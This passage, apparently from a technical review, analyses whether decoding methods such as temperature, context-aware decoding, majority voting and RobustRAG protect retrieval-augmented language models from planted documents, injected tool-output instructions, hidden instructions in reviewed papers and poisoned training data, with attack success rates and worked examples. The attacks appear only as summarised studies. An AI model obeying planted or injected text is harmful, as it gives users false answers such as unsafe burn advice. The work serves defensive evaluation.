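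The *PoisonedRAG* comparison therefore shows that sampling doesn't protect a system when nearly all its evidence is false, but it provides little evidence about a system that retrieves one planted text and four genuine ones. Zou and colleagues tested that mixture at the default temperature, and the black-box attack succeeded on 48% of Natural Questions. The rate rose to 76% with two planted texts out of five and 84% with three. They also attacked an agent that could search several times before answering, with success rates of 72%, 58% and 52% on the three question sets. Varying the temperature in any of these conditions would have been a better test, but the comparison at T = 1.0 kept the default of five planted texts per question.

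### One planted document, with a defence switched on

A more recent check could more easily have shown a difference between greedy and sampled decoding. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (Dekel, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2026) presents a defence that changes how a model processes its documents. Normally, a model reading a document can draw on the documents earlier in the prompt, so a planted page can affect how it represents a legitimate one. The defence blocks this influence, but the question and the answer can still draw on all the documents.

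Dekel and his co-authors used a temperature of 0.1 in their main experiments, following Zou and colleagues. They then varied the temperature for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Natural Questions, using a test set of 1,000 questions. Exactly one of the five or ten documents in the prompt was planted:

| Temperature | ASR, 5 documents | Accuracy, 5 documents | ASR, 10 documents | Accuracy, 10 documents |
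|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 33% | 17% | 35% |
| 0.3 | 24% | 33% | 15% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 33% | 15% | 32% |
| 0.8 | 21% | 31% | 15% | 32% |
| 1.0 | 21% | 32% | 13% | 32% |

With five documents, the success rate was two percentage points lower at T = 1.0 than with greedy decoding. The 95% interval for this change is about −5.6 to +1.6 points, assuming independent answers. Dekel and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the best result and those at other temperatures.

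This result is more informative than one near the ceiling because the decoding method could have had a large average effect. In the two-answer model, a sampled success rate of 21% at T = 1 would be compatible with a greedy rate anywhere between 0 and 42%. The researchers measured a greedy rate of 23%, so they didn't find a large average effect.

With five documents, at least 44% of replies under greedy decoding and at least 47% at T = 1.0 contained neither the planted answer nor the correct one. Sampling may have moved a few replies from the planted answer to another wrong answer or a refusal, which would lower the attack's success rate without helping the user.

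The defence was on throughout, so these figures don't show how temperature affects an undefended system. In the main comparison at T = 0.1, the attack succeeded 41% of the time against the undefended system and 17% against the defended one. Without the defence, the planted and correct answers might be nearly tied on more questions, and decoding matters most for those questions.

The paper also gives two different success rates with the defence at T = 0.1, 17% in the main comparison and 25% in the temperature check, although it describes the same set-up for both. It does not explain this eight-point gap, which is twice the range across temperatures. The rates within the temperature check are still comparable with one another if everything else stayed fixed, but comparing them with rates from elsewhere in the paper would be unwise.

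### Injected instructions at three settings

The largest difference in these checks comes from prompt injection. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, looked for places inside a model where editing its internal state would stop it from obeying injected commands. They tested whether their edit still worked under sampling, using Qwen2.5 7B and 300 prompts:

| Decoding | ASR, no edit | ASR, with edit | Normal tasks completed, no edit |
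|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46.0% | 26.0% | 88.3% |
| T = 0.3, top-p 0.90 | 48.4% | 27.5% | 87.8% |
| T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 52.1% | 29.8% | 86.5% |

Yu and colleagues found that the edit lowered the success rate by 20.0, 20.9 and 22.3 points at the three decoding settings, so its effect didn't depend on greedy decoding. They note that higher temperatures modestly raised the unedited model's success rate.

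That rise is 6.1 points between greedy decoding and T = 0.7. If the two settings had used separate prompts, the standard error of the difference would be:

√((0.460 × 0.540 + 0.521 × 0.479) / 300) ≈ 0.041, or 4.1 points

The 95% interval is therefore 6.1 ± 8.0 points, or −1.9 to +14.1. The data are compatible with no effect and with one large enough to concern anyone running an agent. For T = 0.3, the difference is 2.4 points, with an interval from −5.6 to +10.4. Without pairing, reliably detecting a gap of about six points would take over 1,000 prompts per setting, according to the earlier sample-size calculation.

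A paired analysis could settle more with the same data. If d is the share of prompts on which the two settings give different outcomes, the standard error becomes:

√((d − 0.061²) / 300)

The interval would be about +1.1 to +11.1 points if the outcomes differed on 20% of prompts, and −1.0 to +13.2 if they differed on 40%. It would include zero if they differed on more than about 29%. Yu and colleagues ran paired tests when they compared places to edit the model, but their table of decoding settings has a separate interval for each rate. To compare the settings with a paired test, they would only need to count the prompts on which the attack succeeded under one setting and failed under the other.

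A rate of 52.1% on 300 prompts is 156.3 prompts, which isn't a whole number, so the sampled rates may be averages over several draws per prompt. If so, the true intervals would be somewhat narrower.

Top-p rose from 0.90 to 0.95 along with temperature, and both changes made unlikely tokens more available. An operator can use the comparison to see the effect of moving from greedy decoding to one of these sampling settings, but not to determine how much of that effect comes from temperature. Without an attack, the model's task completion rate was 1.8 points lower at T = 0.7 than with greedy decoding. Some of the attacker's extra successes may therefore reflect a general loss of reliability, though completed attacks and failed tasks are too different for us to subtract one figure from the other.

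A moderate average success rate also doesn't show how close the individual cases were. In the greedy tests of Qwen2.5 7B, some kinds of injected instruction succeeded every time and others never did. A success rate of 46% could come from prompts where the competing outputs are all almost equally probable, or from a mix of near-certain successes and failures. Sampling would change many more individual outcomes in the first case.

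Finally, these prompts contained commands in the output of software tools, so the result is weak evidence about false statements in retrieved documents.

### Evidence from neighbouring attacks

Several studies have varied decoding in attacks that don't involve retrieved falsehoods. They are useful as indirect evidence, especially where success rates are moderate.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, studied instructions hidden in scientific papers that AI systems review. They measured the average rating out of 10 instead of a success rate. The hidden instruction used in their temperature check raised DeepSeek-Chat's average rating from 7.06 to nearly 10. In that check, which covered 50 papers, the average rating with the instruction was 10.00 at T = 0, 9.88 at T = 0.2, 9.96 at T = 0.5 and 9.92 at T = 0.9.

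The researchers correctly conclude that high temperature doesn't explain the attack's success, because the attack worked perfectly at T = 0. But the ratings had no room to rise, and the only difference between T = 0 and T = 0.9 was that four of the 50 papers got a 9 instead of a 10. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a better model for measuring the effect of temperature. The same instruction raised its average rating only from 7.03 to 8.94, so temperature could have moved the average up or down. This is also true of GPT-5, whose average rose from 5.73 to 5.93.

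False details in medical prompts are closer to false documents. For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote short patient cases that each included one fabricated test, sign or condition, and counted a failure whenever a model elaborated on the fabrication. The preprint, *Large Language Models Are Highly Vulnerable to Adversarial Hallucination Attacks* (2025), describes 5,400 outputs from 300 cases, six models and three conditions: default settings, a prompt designed to reduce errors, and temperature 0.

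The protective prompt cut the average failure rate from 66% to 44%. Temperature 0 brought no significant improvement, and Omar and colleagues report the same finding in the version published in *Communications Medicine*. Failure rates were well below 100%, which left room for an effect. With 1,800 outputs per condition, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.4 percentage points if all the outputs were independent. The actual detectable difference may differ because all six models saw the same cases. The result is good evidence against a large benefit from temperature 0, but not against a small one. The fabricated detail was part of the user's prompt, and the models had no competing documents to compare it with.

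The most precise comparison of averages concerns poisoned training data. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) trained models on data with about 1% of the examples poisoned, then counted how often the models' output mentioned the attacker's chosen name, place, animal or year. They compared greedy decoding with sampling at T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 and top-k 64. The test covered three models and 16 versions of the attack, all on the task of writing a text from a title.

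The average success rate was 38.4% with greedy decoding and 38.9% with sampling, a difference of 0.4 points before rounding. It would be easy for large effects in opposite directions to cancel out in such an average, but they didn't. The average difference within each combination of model and attack, ignoring its direction, was only 1.8 points. With 500 test prompts and three sampled runs per combination, chance alone would produce an average of roughly two points if the outputs were independent. The weaker and stronger attacks also behaved alike:

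| Type of attack | Greedy | Sampled |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed term, one mention per poisoned example | 22.0% | 22.7% |
| One fixed term, five mentions | 61.2% | 60.9% |
| Any term in a category, one mention | 20.2% | 20.8% |
| Any term in a category, five mentions | 50.3% | 51.0% |

Greedy decoding lowered the rates near 20% and raised those near 60%, as we might expect from the rounding described earlier, but no difference exceeded 0.7 points. The differences may be small because the texts were about 500 words long. A name can appear at many points in a long text, so greedy decoding doesn't settle the outcome in one step as it does with a yes-or-no answer. Short factual answers may therefore not behave the same way. The results may also not carry over to planted documents, because these change only the model's input, while poisoned training changes the model itself.

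Attacks that try to extract a system's documents could depend much more on decoding than attacks that plant a short false answer. Suppose an extraction succeeds only if the model copies a 100-token passage exactly, and the model gives the right next token a probability of 99% at every step. Greedy decoding would copy the passage every time, but sampling at T = 1 would do so on only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of attempts. At the same probability per token, sampling would still reproduce a three-token planted answer 97% of the time. A large fall in exact copying at high temperature would therefore be weak evidence that sampling protects users from false answers. Measuring only exact copies would also miss private text that leaked with a word or two changed.

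### Comparing the results

The table shows how each result changed between greedy or low-temperature decoding and the higher-temperature setting. The clinical study instead compared temperature 0 with default settings.

| Study | Model | Type of evidence | Settings | Sample | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Five models from 2023 | Five planted documents | T = 0.1 and T = 1.0 | 100 questions per model | ASR +0.6 points on average |
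| Dekel and colleagues | Llama 8B, defence on | One planted document in 5 | Greedy and T = 1.0 | 1,000 questions | ASR −2 points |
| Dekel and colleagues | Llama 8B, defence on | One planted document in 10 | Greedy and T = 1.0 | 1,000 questions | ASR −2 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Injected instructions | Greedy and T = 0.3, top-p 0.90 | 300 prompts | ASR +2.4 points |
| Yu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | Injected instructions | Greedy and T = 0.7, top-p 0.95 | 300 prompts | ASR +6.1 points |
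| Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | DeepSeek-Chat | Instructions hidden in papers | T = 0 and T = 0.9 | 50 papers | Rating −0.08 out of 10 |
| Omar and colleagues | Six models | Fabricated clinical details | Default and T = 0 | 300 cases | No significant improvement at T = 0 |
| Sun and colleagues | Three models, 7B to 9B | Poisoned training data | Greedy and T = 0.7, top-p 0.95, top-k 64 | 48 combinations, 500 prompts each | ASR +0.4 points |

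The differences don't all have the same sign, and most are too small to distinguish from chance. Averaging them would be a mistake, because the rows measure different things and the effect of sampling should depend on how many questions in each test leave the model nearly split between answers. None of the rows tests a current frontier model with no special defence reading one planted document among several genuine ones, which is the case that matters most to someone running a RAG system today. *RAG-Stress*, which included GPT-5.6, comes closest, but its sampled and greedy runs were not a matched pair.

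A small difference in averages also doesn't show how many individual outcomes changed. In the five-document test by Dekel and colleagues, the attack succeeded on about 230 of 1,000 questions with greedy decoding and about 210 at T = 1.0. The outcome could have changed on only about 20 questions, if the attack succeeded on the same 210 both times, or on as many as 440, if it never succeeded on the same question twice.

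## Decoding methods that change the weight given to the documents

Some decoding methods change how strongly the retrieved documents influence the token scores. Unlike temperature, top-k and top-p, these methods can change which token ranks first, so greedy decoding can give a right answer at one setting and a wrong one at another, even with the same documents.

### Amplifying the documents

Context-aware decoding (CAD) runs the model twice for each token, once with the documents in the prompt and once with the question alone. It then combines the two scores:

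new score = (1 + a) × score with documents − a × score without documents

The developer sets the parameter a, usually to 1; a value of 0 gives ordinary decoding. Positive values raise the probability of tokens that the documents made more likely and lower the probability of tokens that the model favoured without them. The aim is to help a model that still relies on outdated parametric knowledge after reading a newer, correct document.

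Suppose, in the two-answer model, that the planted answer has a probability of 0.1 without the documents and 0.4 with them. At a = 1, each answer's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the documents, divided by its probability without them:

Planted answer: 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6

Correct answer: 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4

The two figures add up to 2, so the planted answer's probability rises to 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. Greedy decoding, which gives the correct answer without CAD, now gives the planted one. Sampling at T = 1 gives the planted answer on 80% of runs instead of 40%. Two sampled runs agree 68% of the time instead of 52%, so CAD makes the system more consistent but less accurate in this example.

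No temperature setting could raise the planted answer above 50%, but CAD can because it subtracts a different amount from each token's score. In this example, any value of a above about 0.23 puts the planted answer first.

CAD's formula does not depend on which answer is true, so the same arithmetic helps when the document is right and the model's parametric knowledge is wrong. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 without the document and 0.4 with it, CAD raises that probability to 0.8, and the greedy answer changes from wrong to right.

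Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, express CAD and several later methods through one formula with a weight w:

new probability ∝ (probability without documents)^(1 − w) × (probability with documents)^w

A weight of 0 ignores the documents, a weight of 1 is ordinary decoding, and CAD uses a weight of 1 + a. Weights between 0 and 1 reduce the documents' influence without removing it. At w = 0.5, the probability of the planted answer in the first example falls from 40% to 21%, but the probability of the correct answer in the second falls by the same amount. A developer who doesn't know which documents are right can't choose a fixed weight that suits both cases.

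### What the adaptive methods measure

Later methods adjust the weight at each token, using measurements of the model's two predictions.

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2024), a different team from the Yuan and colleagues who studied rounding errors, introduced COIECD in *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint*. The method calculates each token's surprise, which is the negative logarithm of its probability when the model has the documents. It then compares this surprise to the entropy of the model's prediction without the documents. Entropy measures uncertainty and is zero when the model is certain of the next token. At the recommended settings, tokens whose surprise falls within an allowed band keep their ordinary scores, and tokens outside it get CAD scores with a = 1.

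But in the published formula, the entropy is the same for every candidate token at a given step, so it cancels out when the formula converts the differences into shares that add up to 1, and the result depends only on the probabilities with the documents. If at least two tokens have more than a quarter of the top token's probability, those tokens get CAD scores. If one token dominates, all the plausible tokens keep their ordinary scores.

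Adaptive contrastive decoding (ACD) compares the entropy of the two predictions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Contrastive Decoding in Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Handling Noisy Contexts*, set the weight to

w = entropy without documents / (entropy without documents + entropy with documents)

This weight is between 0 and 1. It is small when the model is confident without the documents and less confident with them, which often happens when a passage is irrelevant.

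AdaCAD (2025) replaces CAD's fixed a with the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two predictions, which is 0 when they are identical and, measured in bits, 1 when they have no tokens in common. AdaCAD therefore adjusts the prediction little when the documents agree with what the model would predict without them. But the weight it gives the documents never falls below 1, and it is highest when they contradict the model most strongly, as a planted document often would.

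*CoCoA* (Khandelwal, Gupta and Agrawal, 2025) combines a divergence that is more sensitive to unlikely tokens (Rényi divergence), the change in entropy when the documents are added, and the gap between the two most probable tokens with the documents. The published formula produces a weight between 0 and 1, but Jiang and colleagues found that the public code adds a further term and that its default weight is 1.5. This would explain why CoCoA follows the documents more than ordinary decoding does in Khandelwal and colleagues' results. A weight below 1 would be unlikely to have that effect.

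Jiang and colleagues' own method, adaptive regime routing (ARR), can raise or lower the weight given to the documents. It compares the top token's probability with the documents to the top token's probability without them. If the documents make the model more confident, the weight is 1 plus the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Otherwise it is 1 minus the divergence.

The next table shows each method's results for the two-answer model. The planted answer has a probability of 10% without the documents, and the three columns represent increasingly persuasive documents. The COIECD results rest on the assumption that all other tokens are far less likely than the two answers.

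| Method | Weak document | Stronger document | Very persuasive document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 40% | 60% | 95% |
| CAD, a = 1 | 80% | 95% | over 99% |
| COIECD | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| ACD | 17% | 21% | 73% |
| AdaCAD | 44% | 72% | over 99% |
| CoCoA, default code | 62% | 85% | over 99% |
| ARR | 36% | 46% | over 99% |

The table shows how often sampling at T = 1 gives the planted answer. Greedy decoding gives the planted answer wherever the rate is above 50%. ACD and ARR correct the greedy answer in the middle column. Both fail to correct it in the last column, where ARR makes the planted answer more likely. They fail because they treat the model's confidence as a sign of reliability, and a persuasive false document makes the model confident.

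The table also applies when the document is correct and the model's parametric knowledge is wrong, in which case high figures are good. In the middle column, ACD would then leave the correct answer at 21%, whereas ordinary greedy decoding would have chosen it.

### Results with correct and incorrect documents

Jiang and colleagues built a test that separates these cases. They collected 6,471 facts about people, places and scientific terms, and asked each model about every fact in three wordings, without documents. They used the answers to sort the facts into those the model knew, those it didn't, and uncertain ones, which they excluded. They then paired the remaining facts with either a correct passage or a copy of it in which another name of the same type replaced the answer. In one altered passage, John Adams is the first president of the United States.

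Each condition had 400 questions, and all methods used greedy decoding. These are the shares of answers from Llama 3 8B that exactly matched the correct answer:

| Method | Correct passage, model didn't know | Incorrect passage, model knew | Correct passage, model knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy | 59.5% | 4.5% | 64.8% |
| CAD | 21.8% | 0.8% | 21.3% |
| COIECD | 30.3% | 1.8% | 35.0% |
| AdaCAD | 51.5% | 3.3% | 48.5% |
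| CoCoA | 31.3% | 1.0% | 30.0% |
| ARR | 75.0% | 33.3% | 76.8% |

ARR improved all three results for this model. With incorrect passages, it recovered about a third of the accuracy lost to those passages, relative to the 91.5% the model scored on the same questions with no passage. The other three base models scored 15.8% to 22.5% with incorrect passages under ARR, compared with 1.0% to 5.3% under ordinary greedy decoding. When those models were given correct passages on facts they hadn't learned, ARR lowered their scores by 2 to 4 points.

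A fixed weight made the trade-off steeper. At w = 0.5, Llama 3 8B scored 42.5% with incorrect passages but only 40.8% with correct passages on unknown facts. At w = 0.75, the figures were 17.8% and 70.5%.

CAD lowered scores partly by changing the form of the answers. Asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama 3 8B correctly began with "Sudan" but continued with a long sentence from the passage, so the answer no longer matched exactly. Qwen2.5 7B cut "Greenland shark" to "Greenland". The test doesn't count how often the models gave the false name, so the failures behind a score of 0.8% with incorrect passages include both planted answers and badly formed ones.

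The prompt also told the models to use only the supplied references, so a model that repeated the false name was following instructions. The test therefore probably underestimates how often models using ordinary decoding would resist a false passage under a less strict prompt.

The results were less favourable for instruction-tuned models, which are closer to what developers deploy. ARR raised the score of Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.8% to 24.5% with incorrect passages but lowered it from 92.5% to 86.8% with correct passages on unknown facts. The score of the chat version of Llama 2 13B rose by 10.5 points in the first case and fell by 17.8 in the second. Results on ordinary question sets were also uneven. On Natural Questions, ARR raised the base Llama 3 8B's score by 4.8 points but lowered Qwen2.5 7B's by 12.

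Kim and colleagues tested ACD on unhelpful passages rather than altered ones. Their system retrieved one Wikipedia passage per question, and they scored questions separately according to whether the passage contained the answer. For Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, greedy decoding scored 63.1% when the passage contained the answer and 14.4% when it did not. CAD scored 58.4% and 10.6%, and ACD scored 62.0% and 18.7%. Compared with greedy decoding, ACD gained 4.3 points when the passage lacked the answer and lost 1.1 points when the passage contained it.

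ACD did little to prevent false answers when the passage contained one. Kim and colleagues also tested it on NQ-Swap, a version of Natural Questions that replaces the answer in each passage with a different name and counts that name as correct. ACD scored about the same as ordinary decoding, so it repeated the false name about as often.

Many papers on these methods count an answer as correct when it matches the altered passage, because they assume that the passage is more reliable than the model. Khandelwal and colleagues report that CoCoA raised Llama 3 8B's score on NQ-Swap from 47.8% to 79.2%, which they present as an improvement. It would be one if the passages were news updates, but if an attacker had altered them, the model would be giving the planted answer about 31 percentage points more often.

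CoCoA's scores on unaltered passages are also in doubt. With Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, Khandelwal and colleagues report 90.4% for CoCoA and 85.7% for ordinary greedy decoding, whereas Jiang and colleagues measured 39.0% and 54.4%. The two set-ups clearly differed, since the greedy scores are so far apart, but the ranking of the two methods was also reversed.

### Keeping answers that the passage already supports

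Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accept or Repair*, addressed CAD's tendency to turn correct answers into wrong ones. Across six models, CAD did this to 12.2% of correct answers on ordinary passages, compared with 2.7% for sampling again. With one such passage, about a basketball team's winning streaks, plain sampling correctly gave the longest streak as 111 games, but CAD changed the answer to "two".

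Accept-or-Repair (AoR) first samples an ordinary answer and keeps it if its exact words appear in the passage. If they don't, AoR tries a replacement from context-aware decoding (CAD), then one from a variant that contrasts the normal prompt with one telling the model to ignore the passage. It returns the first replacement that the passage supports. AoR also samples an answer without the passage and rejects replacements that repeat it when the passage favours a different answer.

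These are the average scores under sampling, where the altered passages come from NQ-Swap and a multiple-choice set called FaithEval:

| Method | Altered passages | Ordinary passages |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 60.3 | 74.7 |
| CAD | 68.1 | 72.6 |
| AdaCAD | 63.4 | 74.8 |
| COIECD | 68.0 | 72.8 |
| AoR | 72.8 | 77.0 |

On ordinary passages, AoR turned only four of 24,639 correct answers into errors. A high score on altered passages again means that the answers followed the passage. Of the answers on NQ-Swap that matched the original passage, AoR's check marked 99.5% for replacement. With a planted document, AoR would likewise accept the planted answer, because its words appear there, and try to replace the correct one. Lee and colleagues warn that support from a passage doesn't make an answer true, and that applications should assess their sources.

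*Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) also tries to avoid changing answers that are already good. Its method, DCRD, uses a small classifier to predict from the model's attention (how much it draws on each part of the text) whether the passage conflicts with the model's parametric knowledge. If the classifier predicts a conflict, DCRD uses a contrastive method similar to CAD. Otherwise, it uses ordinary greedy decoding. With Llama 2 7B on the team's own question set, DCRD raised the score on unaltered passages from 78.1% to 87.3%. On altered passages, it raised the share of answers that followed the passage from 53.8% to 74.8%.

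### The cost of a second run

Ordinary decoding needs one forward pass (one run of the model) per token, while CAD, COIECD, ACD, AdaCAD, CoCoA and ARR each need two. According to Kim and colleagues, CAD and ACD need twice as much computation as greedy decoding, and a related method with a third prompt needs three times as much.

The increase can be smaller in practice because the prompt without documents is short. Lee and colleagues found that CAD processed 1.18 times as many tokens as plain sampling and took 1.32 times as long. AoR processed 1.71 times as many tokens but took 1.30 times as long on ordinary passages, where it usually kept the first answer. Zhou and colleagues measured 0.50 seconds per question for CAD, 0.52 for AdaCAD, 0.96 for DCRD and 2.4 for COIECD.

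All these methods need the model's token probabilities, so they don't work with services that return only text.

### Sampling, greedy decoding and planted documents

Most of these results come from greedy decoding alone, including all the comparisons by Jiang and colleagues and by Khandelwal and colleagues. Lee and colleagues tested CAD, AdaCAD and COIECD under both sampling and greedy decoding, but they chose new settings for the greedy runs. CAD's a, for example, fell from 1 to 0.5. AdaCAD kept the same strength, so its results are the easiest to compare. The scores below average the altered and ordinary passages, and the sampled runs used T = 0.6 or 0.7 with top-p 0.9:

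| Model | Ordinary decoding, sampled | Ordinary decoding, greedy | AdaCAD, sampled | AdaCAD, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5 | 70.2 | 71.9 | 72.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 58.0 | 60.9 | 61.1 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 68.6 | 69.4 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 67.9 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 68.1 |

Greedy decoding scored 0.2 to 0.9 points higher than sampling in every pair. AdaCAD's effect relative to ordinary decoding differed by at most 0.3 points between sampling and greedy decoding, so there is little sign of an interaction. Opposite changes on altered and ordinary passages could cancel out in these averages.

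Comparisons that use only sampling need particular care. Yin, Si and Wang (2025) found in *The Mirage of Performance Gains* that the apparent gains from contrastive decoding in vision-language models came partly from a filter that removed less likely tokens, which made sampling behave like greedy decoding.

None of the experiments described here tested either decoding rule on documents planted by an attacker. The closest substitutes are passages with a swapped name, which, unlike those used in the PoisonedRAG attack, were not written to persuade a model or to rank highly in a search. In most tests, the altered passage was also the only evidence. Lee and colleagues placed it among four passages from other questions, and CAD still raised the NQ-Swap score from 53.8 to 58.8. However, those four passages didn't contain the original answer, so nothing in the prompt contradicted the false one.

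## Drawing several answers and combining them

A system can sample several answers to the same prompt and return the most common one, instead of relying on a single greedy or sampled answer. This method is known as self-consistency. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *SecInfer* that researchers first developed it for tasks with a fixed set of possible answers, where counting votes is easy.

### What a vote does to the odds

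In the two-answer model, each draw gives the planted answer with probability p. With five draws, the planted answer wins if it comes up three, four or five times:

P(planted answer wins) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

At p = 0.6 the three terms are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the planted answer wins 68% of votes. At p = 0.1 it wins fewer than 1%. Here are the four questions used earlier:

| Probability of planted answer | One sample | Vote of 5 | Vote of 25 | Greedy |
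|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 40% | 32% | 15% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 68% | 85% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Average attack success rate | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two runs agree | 67% | 77% | 87% | 100% |

Voting makes the output steadier, but it does so by favouring whichever answer is already most likely. In this model, sampling once at T = 0.5 gives the planted answer 69% of the time at p = 0.6 and 1% at p = 0.1, almost the same as a vote of five, with a fifth of the sampling.

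Voting has an advantage over greedy decoding when the most probable token doesn't lead to the most probable answer. In the earlier example with split wordings, greedy decoding always gave the planted answer. If the program counts both wordings of the correct answer as the same, a vote among five sampled answers gives the planted answer 32% of the time, and a vote among 25 gives it 15% of the time. In the example where the model first chose a page to cite, a vote among five gives the planted answer about 24% of the time.

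A vote also helps against an attacker who can keep retrying a weak attack. If each sample has a 10% chance of giving the planted answer (p = 0.1), an attacker who tries five times will get that answer at least once 41% of the time when the system draws one sample per try, and 4% of the time when it takes a majority vote of five samples per try.

### Five readings of the same page

Drawing more answers gives a better estimate of which answer the model is most likely to give, given its prompt. If a planted page in that prompt has already made the planted answer the most likely one, more draws make the correct answer less likely to win the vote. When each draw has a probability p = 0.6 of giving the planted answer, the correct answer wins 40% of the time with one draw, 32% with five, 15% with 25 and about 2% with 101.

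Liu and colleagues make the same point about injected instructions. Self-consistency works on reasoning problems because wrong answers tend to differ from one another while correct answers match. An injected instruction pushes every sampled answer towards the same wrong output, so the wrong answers match too.

In their tests, self-consistency did better than this argument suggests. They attacked Llama 3.1 8B on six tasks with a handwritten injection that combines several known tricks. The attack success rate (ASR), averaged over eight injected tasks, was 54% to 87% without a defence and 34% to 45% with self-consistency. However, a single answer with step-by-step reasoning had a lower ASR than self-consistency on five of the six tasks, so voting may not be the best explanation for the improvement.

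### Varying the instructions as well as the tokens

SecInfer, the method Liu and colleagues propose, changes both the sampling and the vote. It samples five answers using temperature and top-k, picking one of five system prompts at random for each answer. All five prompts ask for some form of reasoning, and one also tells the model to interpret the question slightly differently than usual.

If the task has a fixed set of answers, SecInfer discards replies outside the set and takes a majority vote among the rest. For open questions, it groups the replies by meaning, takes one from each group, and has a second model choose the reply that best fits the original instruction. This method can select a good reply even if the other four are bad, which a majority vote cannot do.

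Under the same combined attack, SecInfer cut the ASR to zero on all six tasks for Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On a news-sorting task, GPT-4.1's accuracy under attack was 10% without the defence and 86% with it. With the defence and no attack, its accuracy was 87%. The defence increased Llama's time per question on one GPU from 0.09 to 0.61 seconds. Spreading the five draws over five GPUs reduced this to 0.22 seconds.

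The ASR sometimes overstates the protection. When the attackers used an optimisation algorithm to tune the injected text to Llama, the model rarely followed that text (ASR stayed at 2% or less), but its score on one reading test still fell from 0.72 to 0.34.

SecInfer works by detecting replies that don't belong to the task, such as a spam verdict in response to a request for a summary. When Liu and colleagues made the injected task the same type as the real one, both classifying a text as positive or negative, the attack success rate fell only from 90% to 79%. A planted page about burns is closer to this case, since "use ice" does answer a question about first aid. Liu and colleagues didn't test false documents, and I don't expect the near-zero rates to hold there.

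### One vote per passage

A different approach is to give each passage its own prompt, so that a planted page can affect only one answer. The sparse-attention defence described earlier keeps the documents in a shared prompt but stops them from influencing one another. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) present in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, separates the passages completely and combines the answers in one of two ways.

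The first uses keywords. Suppose someone asks "What should I put on a burn?" and the system retrieves five pages, of which the fourth is planted:

1. The model answers from each page alone, and says "I don't know" if the page is no use. The replies are "cool water", "cool tap water", "lukewarm water", "ice" and "I don't know".
2. The system drops the last reply and counts each keyword once per reply. "Water" gets three votes, "cool" two, and "tap", "lukewarm" and "ice" one each.
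3. It removes keywords below a threshold. With a threshold of two, "cool" and "water" remain.
4. The model answers the question again from those keywords, without seeing any page.

The planted page would add only one vote for "ice" even if it repeated the word a hundred times. Whether one vote is enough depends on the threshold, which Xiang and colleagues set for short answers at 0.2 times the number of replies, up to a maximum of three. With ten replies, the threshold is two, which stops a single planted page. With four, it is 0.8, so every keyword gets through, including "ice". A system that retrieves only five pages would need a stricter setting. Reducing replies to keywords also removes negation, so if the first reply had been "cool water, not ice", "ice" would have had two votes and survived.

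The second way is to add up the next-token probabilities from the separate prompts at each step and take the token with the highest total. Suppose each of four genuine pages gives "Cool" a probability of 0.8 and "Ice" 0.1, while the planted page gives "Ice" a probability of 1. The totals are 3.2 for "Cool" and 1.4 for "Ice", so the answer starts with "Cool". For long texts, the system can also require the top token to lead by a minimum margin, and otherwise use the token the model would pick without documents.

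Greedy decoding from the totals picks "Cool" every time, while sampling from them would still start with "Ice" in 1.4 / 5, or 28%, of runs. Xiang and colleagues use greedy decoding throughout because it lets them prove what an attacker can't do.

### What RobustRAG guarantees

The proof is simplest for multiple-choice questions. If the correct option leads the runner-up among the genuine passages by more votes than there are planted passages, nothing the attacker writes can change the result. With four genuine passages and one planted one, the attacker can only turn a 3–1 split into 3–2, but can force a tie if the split is 2–1 with one abstention. The token version has a similar rule, since one passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. The keyword version requires listing every set of keywords the attacker could cause to survive and checking the answer each one produces.

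These are results for RealtimeQA, a set of questions about recent news, with 100 questions and ten passages each. The last column is the share of questions on which the answer stays correct whatever a single planted passage contains:

| Model and method | Ordinary RAG, clean evidence | RobustRAG, clean evidence | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, keywords | 69% | 71% | 38% |
| Mistral 7B, tokens | 69% | 62% | 37% |
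| Llama 2 7B, keywords | 61% | 64% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B, tokens | 61% | 61% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, keywords | 65.4% | 56.4% | 37.8% |

The drop in score on clean evidence therefore ranges from zero to nine points. It was larger for written biographies, where the keyword method lowered Mistral's score from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. Putting three passages in each prompt removed the seven-point loss in the second row but weakened the guarantee, because one planted page spoils a larger share of the votes. The guarantee disappears if half of the ten passages are planted.

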